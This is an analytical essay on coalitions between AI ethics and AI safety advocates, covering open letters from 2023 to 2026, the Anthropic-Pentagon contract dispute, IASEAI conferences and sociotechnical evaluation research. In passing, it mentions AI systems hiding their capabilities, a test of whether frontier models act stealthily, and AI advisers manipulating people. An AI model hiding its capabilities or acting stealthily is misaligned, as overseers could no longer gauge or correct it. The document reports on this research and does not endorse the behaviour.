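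Groups that work on several issues join coalitions more readily than groups with only one. Professional leaders and a clear division of labor also help, because they leave someone free to attend meetings. Groups that make every decision collectively tend to find coalitions harder. An AI coalition may want to ask who can speak for each member when a legislator offers an amendment at night and wants an answer by morning.

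An earlier analysis of many studies found that compatible beliefs were critical to forming a coalition, and sometimes enough on their own. But Van Dyke and Amos also describe a late nineteenth-century campaign against adulterated food whose members had quite different beliefs. Western farmers blamed big business in the East. The Woman's Christian Temperance Union thought impure food gave people a taste for alcohol, and the National Consumers' League believed women should enter politics to protect their households. Haydu, who studied the campaign, concluded that this variety helped it grow.

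Van Dyke and Amos reconcile these findings by looking at how closely the members work together. Groups that cooperate loosely can differ a lot, while groups that meet constantly and plan joint events need more in common. The Public Welfare Foundation (2025) repeated this conclusion in its own review, citing Van Dyke and Amos. Its *Coalition Conditions for Success* (2025) adds that single-issue "coalitions of convenience" suit quick mobilization better than long-term work. So an AI coalition needs more agreement to share a strategy for five years than to testify at one hearing.

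Beliefs about who should lead can matter as much as beliefs about the issue. In the early 1970s, many American women's organizations failed to form coalitions across racial lines, partly because of a widespread belief that people should campaign only on problems that affected them directly. Some partners in an AI coalition may likewise think that the people AI has harmed should lead, and it is unclear whether the other partners would follow them.

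**Threats and opportunities.** A shared threat can unite groups that otherwise keep apart. In Cleveland, chapters of the National Organization for Women had divided along class lines, but they worked together when anti-abortion activists tried to close local clinics. A federal attempt to override state AI laws is a similar threat. Opportunities can also unite groups, and both threats and opportunities tend to bring in donations, which reduces competition between the groups.

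A coalition that depends on a threat may not outlive it. One American antiwar coalition dissolved after the Democrats won the White House, because many of its members had seen Republican leaders as the problem. Coalitions can also split while the threat continues, as United for Peace and Justice and ANSWER, two of the movement's main coalitions, did during the Iraq war. *Coalition dissolution, mobilization, and network dynamics in the U.S. antiwar movement* (2008) examines their split. It is therefore worth asking the members of an AI coalition what they would still want from each other if their opponent gave up.

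Events can also force coalition members to confront a disagreement they had been able to ignore. Feminists for Life, which opposes abortion, had campaigned with the National Organization for Women for the Equal Rights Amendment and against domestic violence. After *Roe v. Wade* made abortion a central issue for feminists, the group had more and more trouble finding partners. An AI coalition might face a similar problem over whether to halt the development of more powerful models, a question its members can leave alone until someone introduces a bill to do it.

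**Resources.** Coalitions take money and staff time, and groups that are short of both often stay out. Partners can also contribute different resources. In Los Angeles, Korean immigrants had more money, while African Americans had more organizing experience and connections. But a coalition that relies on one member's money is vulnerable. The Wisconsin Labor Environmental Network lasted ten years with support staff and other help from unions, and the decline of that help was a major cause of its collapse.

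When partners are unequal, the richer one can also change what the poorer one asks for. The Ogoni, an indigenous people in Nigeria, wanted autonomy above all. To win the support of organizations such as Greenpeace and Amnesty International, they played down that goal and emphasized pollution and economic exploitation, without being ordered to. Safety groups have some very wealthy donors, so an ethics group thinking of joining them should ask who will pay the coalition's staff and whether it could refuse a compromise without losing its own funding.

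A coalition's survival also depends on how its members treat each other. *Coalition‐building and the forging of solidarity across difference and inequality* (Gawerc, 2021) reviews diverse alliances and puts trust and commitment at the center. Van Dyke and Amos describe an interfaith coalition that built trust by having its representatives answer ordinary supporters' questions about what they had done in the coalition's name. In the Wisconsin network, unions and environmental groups gradually took up issues on which they had never taken a position. An AI coalition could follow the interfaith example by having its negotiators report every offer they receive, including those that would benefit only their own group.

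## Did joint open letters unite the two sides or divide them?

The two most famous open letters of 2023 made the quarrel between the two sides worse, although signing a letter takes little effort and should be the easiest thing for them to do together. Later organizers wrote for more groups and won much broader support, but many of the new supporters were unions, churches, parents' groups and conservatives. The best-known AI ethics institutes were still missing from the broadest of these declarations in April 2026, a month after its launch.

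### The pause letter

Eight days after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked every AI laboratory to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. It called for the pause to be public and verifiable, and for governments to impose one if the companies didn't agree quickly. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety rules, which outsiders would audit. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) added that the letter didn't ask anyone to stop other AI research or withdraw products already on the market.

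By early May, 27,565 people had signed the letter, and the total later passed 30,000. Signers included Elon Musk, the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, the head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had co-written the 2019 paper on what each side could learn from the other. A few signers worked in ethics and accountability, including Marc Rotenberg, president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, and Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics. Some signatures were fake. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* mentions two, in the names of Chinese President Xi Jinping and Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun.

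The best-known reply came on March 31 from Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. Their 2021 paper "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" discusses the harms of ever-larger language models. The institute had cited it, in the same footnote as Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, to support a sentence about the risks of AI with "human-competitive intelligence".

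The four agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks to distinguish real from synthetic media, and had proposed them in their own paper. But they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. In DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, they blamed today's harms on the people and companies that deploy automated systems. They wanted regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labor practices. They weren't surprised that the Future of Life Institute, which they called longtermist (devoted to the far future), had written such a letter, but they were dismayed that so many computing professionals had signed it.

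Mitchell also objected to the demand itself, because it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," Mitchell said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. The institute's funding added to the distrust. PC Gamer reported that the Musk Foundation had given it about $4.2 million in 2021, more than any other listed donor.

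The two groups were closer on policy than this exchange suggests. Besides the pause, the signers wanted new regulators, audits, and liability for harm caused by AI, all of which an ethics group could have supported. But signing also meant endorsing an introduction about nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". The introduction mentioned propaganda and lost jobs, but not discrimination, surveillance or the treatment of the workers who label training data. An incompletely theorized agreement lets people support the same policy for different reasons, but this letter opened with the organizers' own reasons.

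A different introduction would probably have persuaded more people on the ethics side to sign, but not all of them. Mitchell was worried about existing models, which a pause on larger ones would have left in use. Some people on the safety side also refused to sign. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that advanced AI could kill everyone, thought a six-month pause was far too short.

No laboratory paused. Musk announced an AI company of his own a few months later.

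### One sentence about extinction

The Center for AI Safety published its Statement on AI Risk on May 30, 2023. David Krueger, an AI researcher then at Cambridge, had suggested limiting it to one sentence because more people could agree on that than on a long letter. The signers declared that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, had signed when Goudarzi (2023) reported on it for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*.

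Altman had criticized the pause letter as short on technical detail. The new statement was easier for a company to accept because it didn't require anyone to stop work, publish anything or spend money. But the executives' signatures made many ethics advocates more suspicious. Gebru objected to hearing about the risk from the "same people who have poured billions of dollars into these companies". Other critics suspected the companies of advertising how powerful their products were, or of trying to shape their own regulation.

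Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, replied that systemic bias and misinformation were urgent too, and that societies can manage several risks at once. This might have reassured more people if it had appeared in the sentence that signatories were asked to sign. Mentioning bias there would also have shown how many of the executives agreed with him.

Politicians noticed the statement. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, shared it and wrote that the government was looking at it carefully. This attention was a success for the safety side, but it did nothing to bring the two sides together.

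Some individuals were more willing to sign with the other side. In 2023 researchers at FAccT, the main AI ethics conference, issued a statement on the harms of AI. Gebru signed it, and so did Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, which is known for exposing bias in face recognition. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who studies how to make AI systems pursue what people want, and David Manheim, who works on catastrophic risk, also signed. Both signed the Pro-Human AI Declaration three years later.

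### Openness divides the sides differently

Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, gathered a different alliance that autumn for its Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness. It was published on October 31, the day before world leaders and AI executives met for Britain's AI Safety Summit. The statement called for openness, transparency and broad access to AI as a way to reduce both current and future harms. Its more than 70 signatories included Deborah Raji, who studies how to audit AI systems, the journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner Maria Ressa, and LeCun and Andrew Ng, two prominent AI researchers who reject most talk of extinction.

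The wording covered both sides' concerns, but many safety advocates disagreed with the remedy. When a developer releases a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), outsiders can study the model and small companies can build on it without permission, but the developer can't take the weights back if someone finds a way to misuse them. The signers acknowledged that people could abuse open models, but said the same was true of closed ones.

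A statement that mentions everyone's fears can still divide people if they disagree about what to do. The letter asking companies to protect independent testers from legal threats made a narrower demand and united people better. It drew a wide range of signers, perhaps because nobody had to take a position on releasing model weights.

### Red lines that nobody had to choose

By September 2025, some organizers had learned to leave more undecided in their appeals. The Global Call for AI Red Lines came from three nonprofit groups: the French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. Ressa announced it at the United Nations General Assembly. More than 200 politicians, scientists and others signed at the start, including ten Nobel laureates. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on clear and verifiable red lines, meaning AI uses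 or behavior to ban outright, and to enforce them strictly.

The organizers suggested some red lines but didn't insist on any. Bans on mass surveillance, social scoring (rating citizens by their behavior) and AI that impersonates people would appeal to ethics advocates. Bans on AI that copies itself, designs biological weapons or controls nuclear weapons would matter more to safety advocates. Because the organizers left the choice to governments, people could sign without deciding which side's red lines should take priority.

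The term "red lines" left its meaning for others to settle, like "reasonable" in the laws Sunstein described, so the signers hadn't agreed on anything a government could adopt. If a government had offered to ban AI-designed pathogens but not mass surveillance, the signers would have had no agreed answer.

No such agreement exists as of December 5, 2026, and with less than four weeks left, the deadline will almost certainly pass without one. The United States objected within days of the launch, and in September 2026 President Trump told the General Assembly that the country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI (Global Times, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026). That month the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, was still calling for international red lines (Stanciuc, *UN rights chief calls for international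 red lines on AI*, 2026). He combined a safety argument with an ethics one, warning of an existential risk and complaining that a handful of men held almost unlimited power over AI.

On November 23, Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Even if they do, the framework will come long after the signers' deadline. A few narrower limits predate the appeal. The European Union's AI Act prohibits certain uses, and the United States and China have agreed that humans, not AI, should decide whether to launch nuclear weapons.

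### A ban on superintelligence

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published another open letter, the Statement on Superintelligence. Superintelligence usually means AI that would outperform people at nearly every mental task. The signers wanted to prohibit its development until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and strong public support for doing it. Unlike a six-month pause, the prohibition had no end date. People who thought extinction was unlikely could still endorse the requirement for public support because they cared about democracy.

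The institute's short introduction listed the loss of jobs and civil liberties among the dangers. According to Hardin (2026), in *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*, the initial signers included Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of modern AI, as well as five Nobel laureates. Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser, signed alongside the right-wing broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck.

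The signatories ranged from celebrities to presidents' advisers and stood out for crossing party lines, but that isn't the same as uniting AI ethics and AI safety advocates. The ban would have applied only to systems that didn't exist yet, so it would have done nothing for someone a tenant-screening program had just rejected.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A few months later, a dispute over a military contract gave AI ethics and AI safety advocates a more concrete shared cause. Anthropic's contract with the US Department of Defense barred the department from using the company's Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance inside the United States. In early 2026 the department asked Anthropic to remove both restrictions.

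In February, Google workers asked their company to set similar red lines on military AI, and OpenAI employees joined the appeal. Senate Democrats also took up the issue, and Adam Schiff proposed a bill to write Anthropic's limits into law.

Ethics and safety advocates could both support these limits without discussing superintelligence. Surveillance has long been a main subject of AI ethics. An ethics advocate might oppose autonomous weapons because they will kill the wrong people and leave nobody to blame, while a safety advocate might oppose them because their makers can't reliably control them. Activists from both camps had already cooperated on military AI, as Stix and Maas noted.

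Unlike the people who signed the red-lines call, the employees knew exactly what they wanted to prohibit. They could also put more pressure on a company than a petition can, because it depends on their work. But they didn't stop OpenAI from making its own deal with the Pentagon that same week, Nguyen (2026) reports in *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance*.

Calling this a coalition of the two sides would overstate it, because the best-known participants were a company, its competitors' employees and a group of senators, and they mostly acted separately. An ethics group might also think the surveillance limit was too weak, since it protected only people in the United States.

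### How the Pro-Human AI Declaration was written

The Future of Life Institute released its most ambitious statement, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, on March 4, 2026. The drafting took several meetings, including an early trial in Manhattan and a final gathering of about 90 people at a Marriott in New Orleans. Nguyen places that gathering in early January, but the declaration's original text gives the dates as January 26–28. The guests didn't know who else was coming until they entered the room.

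The organizers invited nobody from the AI industry. In 2017 the same institute had written its Asilomar AI Principles with the help of people from the leading AI companies. Emilia Javorsky, one of the institute's directors, told Nguyen that leaving the industry out this time was a "very deliberate design choice". She had noticed that corporate interests came to dominate other events because of their size and money. The exclusion applied only to the drafting, and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who later ran Microsoft's consumer AI business, is now a signer.

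Every principle in the declaration won the approval of at least 94% of attendees. That is impressive for a group that included both Bernie Sanders and Trump supporters, though the organizers had chosen the guests. The guest list is private, so outsiders can't check how many of them worked in AI ethics. The NBC News article *Pro-human AI declaration brings together unlikely group calling for trustworthy tech* names three of the drafting organizations, none of which is an AI ethics group: the American Federation of Teachers, the Progressive Democrats of America and the Congress of Christian Leaders.

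The published text has 33 principles, with seven on keeping humans in charge, six on concentrated power, seven on protecting children and human relationships, six on liberty, and seven on making companies accountable. The institute's launch announcement also gives 33, but Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) gives 34.

The ban on superintelligence remains, in nearly the same words as in October, but is now one principle among many. Others would require companies to test chatbots for their effect on suicidal thoughts and forbid them to exploit children's emotional attachment. The signers also oppose AI monopolies and government bailouts, and want companies to be liable for defects in their products. Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, helped with the drafting. She told Nguyen that the union and the institute had been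 "on parallel tracks for quite a while without knowing it".

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) calls for several things ethics advocates had wanted for years, including corporate liability, privacy rights and limits on the power of a few companies. But none of its 33 principles mentions discrimination, race or policing. If a false face-recognition match led police to arrest someone, the principles on liability and on explaining failures would help afterwards, but no principle requires the system to work equally well for everyone.

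The drafters may have left discrimination out to keep conservatives' support. Joe Allen, a former correspondent for Bannon's show who attended, told Nguyen that people already sorted AI models by party, with Grok seen as "based" and Anthropic's as "woke." Given that divide, a principle about racial bias would have been harder to pass than one about children.

In a separate statement published with the Declaration, the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, which is linked to the largest American union federation, added some of what was missing. It warned of "discriminatory and anti-worker outcomes" and called for stronger collective bargaining and protection of workers' civil rights. It also rejected the idea that AI adoption is inevitable, as DAIR did at its founding. But the Declaration's other signers didn't have to endorse that statement.

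The text also omits both of Anthropic's red lines. Allen recalled that the group in New Orleans quickly agreed that AI alone should not control lethal autonomous weapons, but the final version covers only weapons of mass destruction. According to TechCrunch's *A roadmap for AI, if anyone will listen* (2026), the drafters had finished before the Pentagon dispute came to a head. They might well have included both red lines if they had met a month later.

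### Who signed the Declaration and who stayed out

More than 40 organizations backed the Declaration at its launch, and by December 2026 the totals had reached 313 organizations and 908 individuals. These numbers make the support look deeper than it is. The April list of organizations includes major unions and national advocacy groups, but also a travel website and a translators' training center. Several names on it appear twice.

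Signers also commit to less than the text suggests. They agree only with the "spirit" of the principles, and the introduction is in the institute's name alone. This let organizations join despite reservations. The Project Liberty Institute, for example, signed with a note that some of the liability provisions would need more work.

The Future of Life Institute also commissioned a poll of 1,004 likely voters. In *New Poll* (2026), 80% preferred human control and corporate accountability to fast development with few rules, as did 73% of Trump voters and 89% of Harris voters. But the first option also included privacy and protection for children, so it was hard to turn down. The poll shows that the principles are popular, but it doesn't show which ones voters would give up to get the others.

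The safety organizations on the April list include ControlAI, PauseAI and Encode. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, Tech Justice Law and TechEquity, which works on technology and economic inequality, also signed. So did two older watchdog groups with broader agendas, Public Citizen and Common Cause. Meredith Whittaker, who co-founded AI Now and now leads the Signal Foundation, signed as an individual.

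DAIR, AI Now, Data & Society, the Algorithmic Justice League and the Center for Democracy and Technology are not on that list. Their absence doesn't necessarily mean they were opposed. Some groups may never have been asked, and the Center for AI Safety and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute are also missing, even though people from both signed as individuals.

But these ethics groups do sign joint statements. In July 2025, DAIR, Data & Society, the Center for Democracy and Technology and the racial-justice group Color of Change joined the People's AI Action Plan, which the AI Now Institute presented as an answer to President Trump's industry-backed AI policy. The ethics groups had helped organize the alliance behind the plan, while a safety group convened the Declaration and wrote its introduction. Who was in charge may matter as much as the missing words about discrimination.

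### What signers did next

Weingarten hoped the Declaration would lead to a lasting alliance that could make legislators nervous, and told Nguyen that "you start with a statement of principles." Most of the 2023 signers never went beyond such a statement. A signature doesn't oblige anyone to attend a meeting or refuse a deal, and a general statement gives legislators nothing to vote on, unlike a letter to Congress about a particular bill.

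Some of the follow-up to the Declaration was more publicity. The campaign group Ekō is seeking a million public signatures through its *Pro Human Declaration* website and plans to deliver them to policymakers and company executives. The Future of Life Institute had already started an advertising campaign in five states, with a budget of up to $8 million, but that was not a joint project.

Humans First, a group whose staff includes Allen and a co-founder of Women for Trump, has been organizing events for people from both the left and the right. Half an hour into one meeting in a New York church, David Sacks, then one of the administration's leading AI advisers, called the group "a censorship power play", according to NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI*.

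The Pro-Human AI Coalition comes closest to lasting joint work. It has more than 50 member organizations on four continents, and its co-founders include Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute and Frank McCourt of Project Liberty. It has a chief executive and separate programs for coordinating policy, designing safer and more open AI systems, working with countries other than the United States and China, testing campaign messages, and creating demand for better products. Choosing which bills to support will require members to agree on much more than the spirit of 33 principles.

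## What came of conferences and research agendas built for both sides?

In February 2025, Margaret Mitchell, who had criticized the Future of Life Institute's pause letter two years earlier, spoke at the same Paris conference as Max Tegmark, the institute's president. The organizer, the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), wants to be a shared professional association for the two research communities. Meetings like this have brought people from both sides together and produced a volume of peer-reviewed papers. There is much less evidence that they have changed whom researchers work with.

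### What the research agendas ask for

The meetings grew out of an older argument about what safety research should cover. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), co-written by Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, turned vague worries about AI accidents into five technical problems that researchers could start experimenting on. One was how to prevent side effects that a system's designers forgot to rule out. For example, a cleaning robot might knock over a vase because going around it would take longer.

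In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) compared this vocabulary with real failures of deployed systems. It captured a range of them, but Raji and Dobbe concluded that researchers also need a sociotechnical view to understand why safeguards work or fail in practice. If a self-driving test car hit a cyclist because its software mistook the bicycle for a plastic bag, the 2016 vocabulary would describe that mistake well. But if the company had also assigned ten-hour shifts to the employee in the car who was supposed to brake, better software would fix only part of the problem. Raji and Dobbe want researchers to start with what happened in actual deployments.

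Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, took this argument to a larger audience in "AI Safety on Whose Terms?", published in *Science* in 2023. They noted that big AI companies were reportedly investing in safety research while cutting the teams that dealt with harm from their current products. Britain had just put £100 million into a new AI taskforce. Lazar and Nelson thought the technical agenda behind this spending couldn't answer the most important questions. They wanted researchers to take a sociotechnical approach, studying a system's risks together with the society around it, because they thought only this could limit either current or future dangers.

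The ethics side welcomed this. Data & Society's *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach* put the article first on its reading list. A safety researcher might reply that studying institutions won't reveal whether a model is hiding what it can do, and that finding out takes technical work on the model. Lazar doesn't seem to disagree. He has since called for combining "deep technical work" with an equally strong understanding of incentives and power.

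*AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), by Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, makes a different case for broadening the field. In a systematic literature review, which selects papers by rules set in advance, they found much safety research on practical problems with existing systems, such as resisting attacks and explaining outputs. They concluded that AI safety largely continues the safety engineering already done for other technologies. They argued that presenting it as mainly about extinction can drive away researchers with other motives and lead people who doubt such predictions to resist useful safety measures. They asked the field to accept contributors whatever their reasons for caring about safety.

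That would make the field more welcoming, but it might not bring in many people from AI ethics, because the two fields have little overlap in technical work such as resisting attacks.

### Two days at Stanford

Lazar helped organize the Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety at Stanford on November 16 and 17, 2023. Two Stanford institutes, the McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society and the Institute for Human-Centered AI, hosted it with Lazar's MINT Lab in Australia. Valenzuela and Harding (2024), in *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety*, name no other funder. By their account, each talk led into a discussion with the audience, so the two groups had to respond to each other's work.

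Speakers from Anthropic and Google DeepMind presented experiments in letting the public write rules for models. Other speakers studied fairness, transparency or the effects of AI on poorer countries. Shazeda Ahmed of UCLA described how the safety community sustains itself through online forums, career advice, forecasting and prizes, and suggested that ethics researchers could learn from its community building. Valenzuela and Harding noted, however, that such a close-knit community can exclude outsiders.

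Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT made the most direct connection between the fields, using a mathematical result from AI safety to argue for including more people. Suppose you want several things but can measure only some of them, so you tell a system to maximize those. Simon Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell had proved that, under mild assumptions, a system that keeps optimizing will eventually make you worse off, with no limit to how much worse. This happens because the system takes resources from whatever you left out to get a little more of what you measured.

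At Stanford, Hadfield-Menell applied the same proof to people whose interests a system ignores. Suppose software assigns a city's 100 buses to shorten waits in two neighborhoods but isn't programmed to count waits in a third. It will move buses out of the third neighborhood until none are left, because each move shortens a wait that it counts. Residents there lose the service they already had, which is worse than missing out on an improvement.

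Some in the audience asked how well the proof applies to real systems, since it assumes that the things people care about are independent. If many riders from the first two neighborhoods change buses in the third, for example, the software may keep some service there for them. Even with that limit, Hadfield-Menell had given safety researchers a reason from their own field to worry about exclusion.

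Shalaleh Rismani of Mila, a Montreal research institute, proposed a method that both fields could use, System Theoretic Process Analysis, which comes from safety engineering. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent, such as a wrongful arrest or a leaked pathogen design. They then map who or what controls each part of the system and look for actions that could cause those losses. But the analysts have to know in advance which losses matter, and the method is harder to apply to a chatbot that people can ask about anything.

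The workshop's participants came from companies and universities, and several discussions returned to the absence of community advocacy groups from AI safety work. A workshop like this can connect researchers without involving the organizations that campaign for laws.

The organizers published a report eight months later. Lazar and others were also planning more events, according to the McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society's *Toward a More Expansive Perspective on AI Safety*.

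### Workshops inside larger conferences

The idea soon reached bigger conferences. At FAccT in 2024, Andrew Smart and colleagues ran a participatory session that drew on safety engineering and labor studies and presented safety as a social and political problem as well as a technical one (MINT Lab, *What is Sociotechnical AI Safety?*). A year later, Feng, Pang and colleagues brought the subject to CHI, the main conference on how people use computers. Their paper *Sociotechnical AI Governance* invited CHI researchers to help design rules for increasingly powerful AI.

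Most of the nine CHI organizers listed university affiliations. One was from Microsoft Research, one was from the Center for Democracy and Technology, and none listed an AI safety organization. This workshop and the FAccT session probably did more to interest ethics and human-computer interaction researchers in safety than to interest safety researchers in those fields. David Krueger, who had suggested the one-sentence extinction statement, told safety researchers in a talk called *Sociotechnical AI safety* that the ethics community had expertise they needed. As far as he could tell, "nobody in our community" understood it very well.

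### IASEAI tries to build something permanent

IASEAI began in 2024 as a nonprofit, with the AI researcher Stuart Russell as president. The steering committee listed in Surf Wiki's *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI* includes Tegmark and Yoshua Bengio as well as Nelson and Kate Crawford. Crawford had called fear of superintelligent machines a distraction in 2016. The committee also includes people from Microsoft and IBM, whereas industry had no part in drafting the Pro-Human AI Declaration.

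The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy democracies, hosted the first conference at its Paris headquarters on February 6 and 7, 2025. Attendance was free but required an invitation and a statement of interest or proposed talk, according to the Civic Tech Field Guide's *Conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)*. ICT4Peace, which took part, lists Mitchell on ethical AI, Crawford on AI's environmental costs, and Tegmark on red lines for existential risk. Everyone could attend the plenary sessions, but specialists could also stay with their own kind of work in separate tracks on subjects such as alignment and interpretability.

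The first conference ended with a ten-point call for action that included binding safety standards and more public money for research. The Center for AI Policy's *IASEAI '25* (2025), written by an attendee from an American advocacy group, observed that most people there were already committed to AI safety.

For the second conference, at UNESCO House in Paris from February 24 to 26, 2026, the organizers tried harder to mix the fields. They ran 15 sessions in parallel tracks but built them around questions that no one field could answer, such as how to protect vulnerable users and what role AI should have in war. Each session closed with a moderated discussion so that people would disagree during the session and not only afterward (IASEAI, 2026, preface).

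More than 800 researchers from 65 countries came, according to Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm On AI Safety* (2026). On the workshop day, Vincent Conitzer, Jobst Heitzig and Wesley Holliday ran a session on social choice, the study of how to turn many people's preferences into one decision. In *Call for Submissions* (2025), Holliday invited papers on training AI with feedback from people who disagree and on corrigibility, or keeping a system open to correction by humans. Ethics researchers care how conflicting feedback is combined because that determines whose views count. Safety researchers need to know how to combine it if they plan to use it to control systems.

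Organizing sessions around questions didn't always bring the two sides together. The Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's *Safety & Ethics Presentation at UNESCO, Paris* lists presenters mainly from human-rights and AI policy groups for a panel on AI, human values and social norms. They included Marc Rotenberg, who had signed the pause letter, but nobody from a safety laboratory.

The conference's main product is its proceedings. IASEAI received 300 papers, accepted 92 after anonymous review, and published 57 of them in full. The volume includes a test of whether frontier models can act stealthily, a proposed treaty against superintelligence, a study of bias in text and images, and a comparison of AI companies' environmental policies with their actual impact. IASEAI evidently interprets its subject broadly, since the volume also includes a model for predicting foot complications in diabetic patients.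 Safety researchers now have a peer-reviewed conference, which they share with ethics researchers.

### Why researchers still find it hard to work together

The most detailed evidence about IASEAI's community comes from an August 2026 study of researchers who attended the conference or worked on similar subjects. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 of them and interviewed 17. Of those surveyed, 32 were technical researchers, 26 were sociotechnical researchers, 25 worked on governance and 10 worked on normative questions, such as what values AI should follow. More than nine in ten lived in North America or Europe.

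Bo and colleagues asked about research that collects data directly from people, such as interviews, experiments and fieldwork. Both fields could use more of it. An ethics researcher may want to know how a benefits system treats the people who depend on it, and a safety researcher may want to know whether people notice when an AI adviser manipulates them. On average, respondents in every group said they would value doing more of this research than they did.

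But technical researchers worked with other disciplines less often than the rest, and they saw less advantage in studying people. In a statistical model of the survey answers, sociotechnical researchers rated human studies 0.74 points more useful than other methods. Technical researchers also preferred human studies, but by 0.32 points less. Everyone's preference was weaker for future dangers, perhaps because it is hard to observe how people will respond to systems that don't exist yet. This matters for bridging because future dangers are the safety side's main concern.

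The biggest barriers were practical. On a scale from 0 to 4, lack of time averaged 2.6, lack of funding 2.3, difficulty finding participants 1.8, and lack of collaborators 1.7. One interviewee abandoned a study expected to cost $300,000 after losing a grant, while another estimated that a purely computational paper costs less than $1,000. Concern about careers averaged only 0.93, but some junior researchers felt it strongly. One doctoral student described trying to "shoehorn in" social questions while making the work look like ordinary AI research to an adviser who cared about benchmarks.

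Some interviewees also doubted that IASEAI was doing enough. They liked having a shared conference, but one governance researcher said "the safety groups have money and presence", and a sociotechnical researcher said the attempts at bridging "didn't quite work this year". These are two people's views, but both are the kind of researcher IASEAI most needs to keep. The divide is probably wider than the study suggests, because Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through a conference meant for both sides, and the interviewees were probably more interested than most in studying people.

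Bo and colleagues warn that requiring more human studies could backfire by encouraging "human-washing", where researchers might add a few participants to make a paper look better grounded without designing the study properly. They recommend paying the real cost of this work and giving students supervisors from two fields. Both would help a student like the one quoted above more than another panel discussion would.

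### Did the meetings lead to joint papers, standards or jobs?

The meetings have led to papers, but it is hard to say how many are joint work that wouldn't have happened otherwise. The study by Bo and colleagues is the best example. They found many of their participants through a database of IASEAI attendees, and three of the six authors work on technical safety as well as on how people use AI. One of the six, Rismani, had spoken at Stanford in 2023, but nobody has shown that either meeting brought the group together.

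Roytburg and Miller's co-authorship figures can't settle whether IASEAI has brought the two sides together, because the data stop in 2025 and don't include IASEAI. Their paper *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, published in IASEAI's proceedings, describes the divide as a "defining challenge" for the association's members.

There is no evidence that any of these meetings produced a technical standard. IASEAI's 2025 call for binding standards came just before a summit in Paris where the United States and Britain refused to sign even the summit's own pledges. There are also no figures on how many people found jobs, grants or supervisors in the other field through these events. Bo and colleagues' recommendations on mentoring suggest that such openings are still scarce.

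IASEAI could learn more about joint papers from its records of whose submissions it accepted and rejected in 2026. In a few years, it could check which group had written more with people from the other field, focusing on papers that narrowly passed or failed review so that differences in quality mattered less. If both groups had written across fields about equally, the organizers would have good reason to spend less on panels and more on shared students and research grants.

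## What happened when AI companies put ethics and safety work together?

Inside an AI company, ethics and safety researchers may work on the same model for the same boss. Some of them have developed methods that are useful to both fields, such as testing how a system affects people as well as what it can do, and asking the public to write a chatbot's rules. But between 2020 and 2026, Google, Twitter, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI dismissed, broke up or reorganized groups that worked on ethics or safety, usually while promising that the work would continue.

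### Testing more than the model

In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023), Weidinger, Rauh and their colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed testing AI at three layers: what a system can do, what happens when people use it, and how it affects society. Like Lazar and Nelson, they argued that testing the technology alone can't establish whether it is safe.

They illustrated the layers with misinformation. Suppose a company is about to release a chatbot that voters will use to ask about an election. At the first layer, capability, testers ask it factual questions and compare the answers with reliable sources. The number of false answers is a poor measure of harm, though. Nobody will believe a video of a cat scuba diving, but a slightly wrong closing time for a polling station could keep people from voting.

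At the second layer, human interaction, researchers test whether the chatbot misleads people. They might have some people use it and others not, then compare what the two groups believe. The result can depend on people's political loyalties and how much they trust the source. Researchers can also use these tests to find remedies that backfire. For example, labeling some content as fake can make people more likely to believe unlabeled content.

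At the third layer, systemic impact, researchers look at whole populations. They could measure how much AI-generated falsehood is circulating after the release, and whether people trust the news less. This evidence is closest to what the public cares about, but it comes after any damage, and one chatbot's effect is hard to separate from everything else that happens in an election year.

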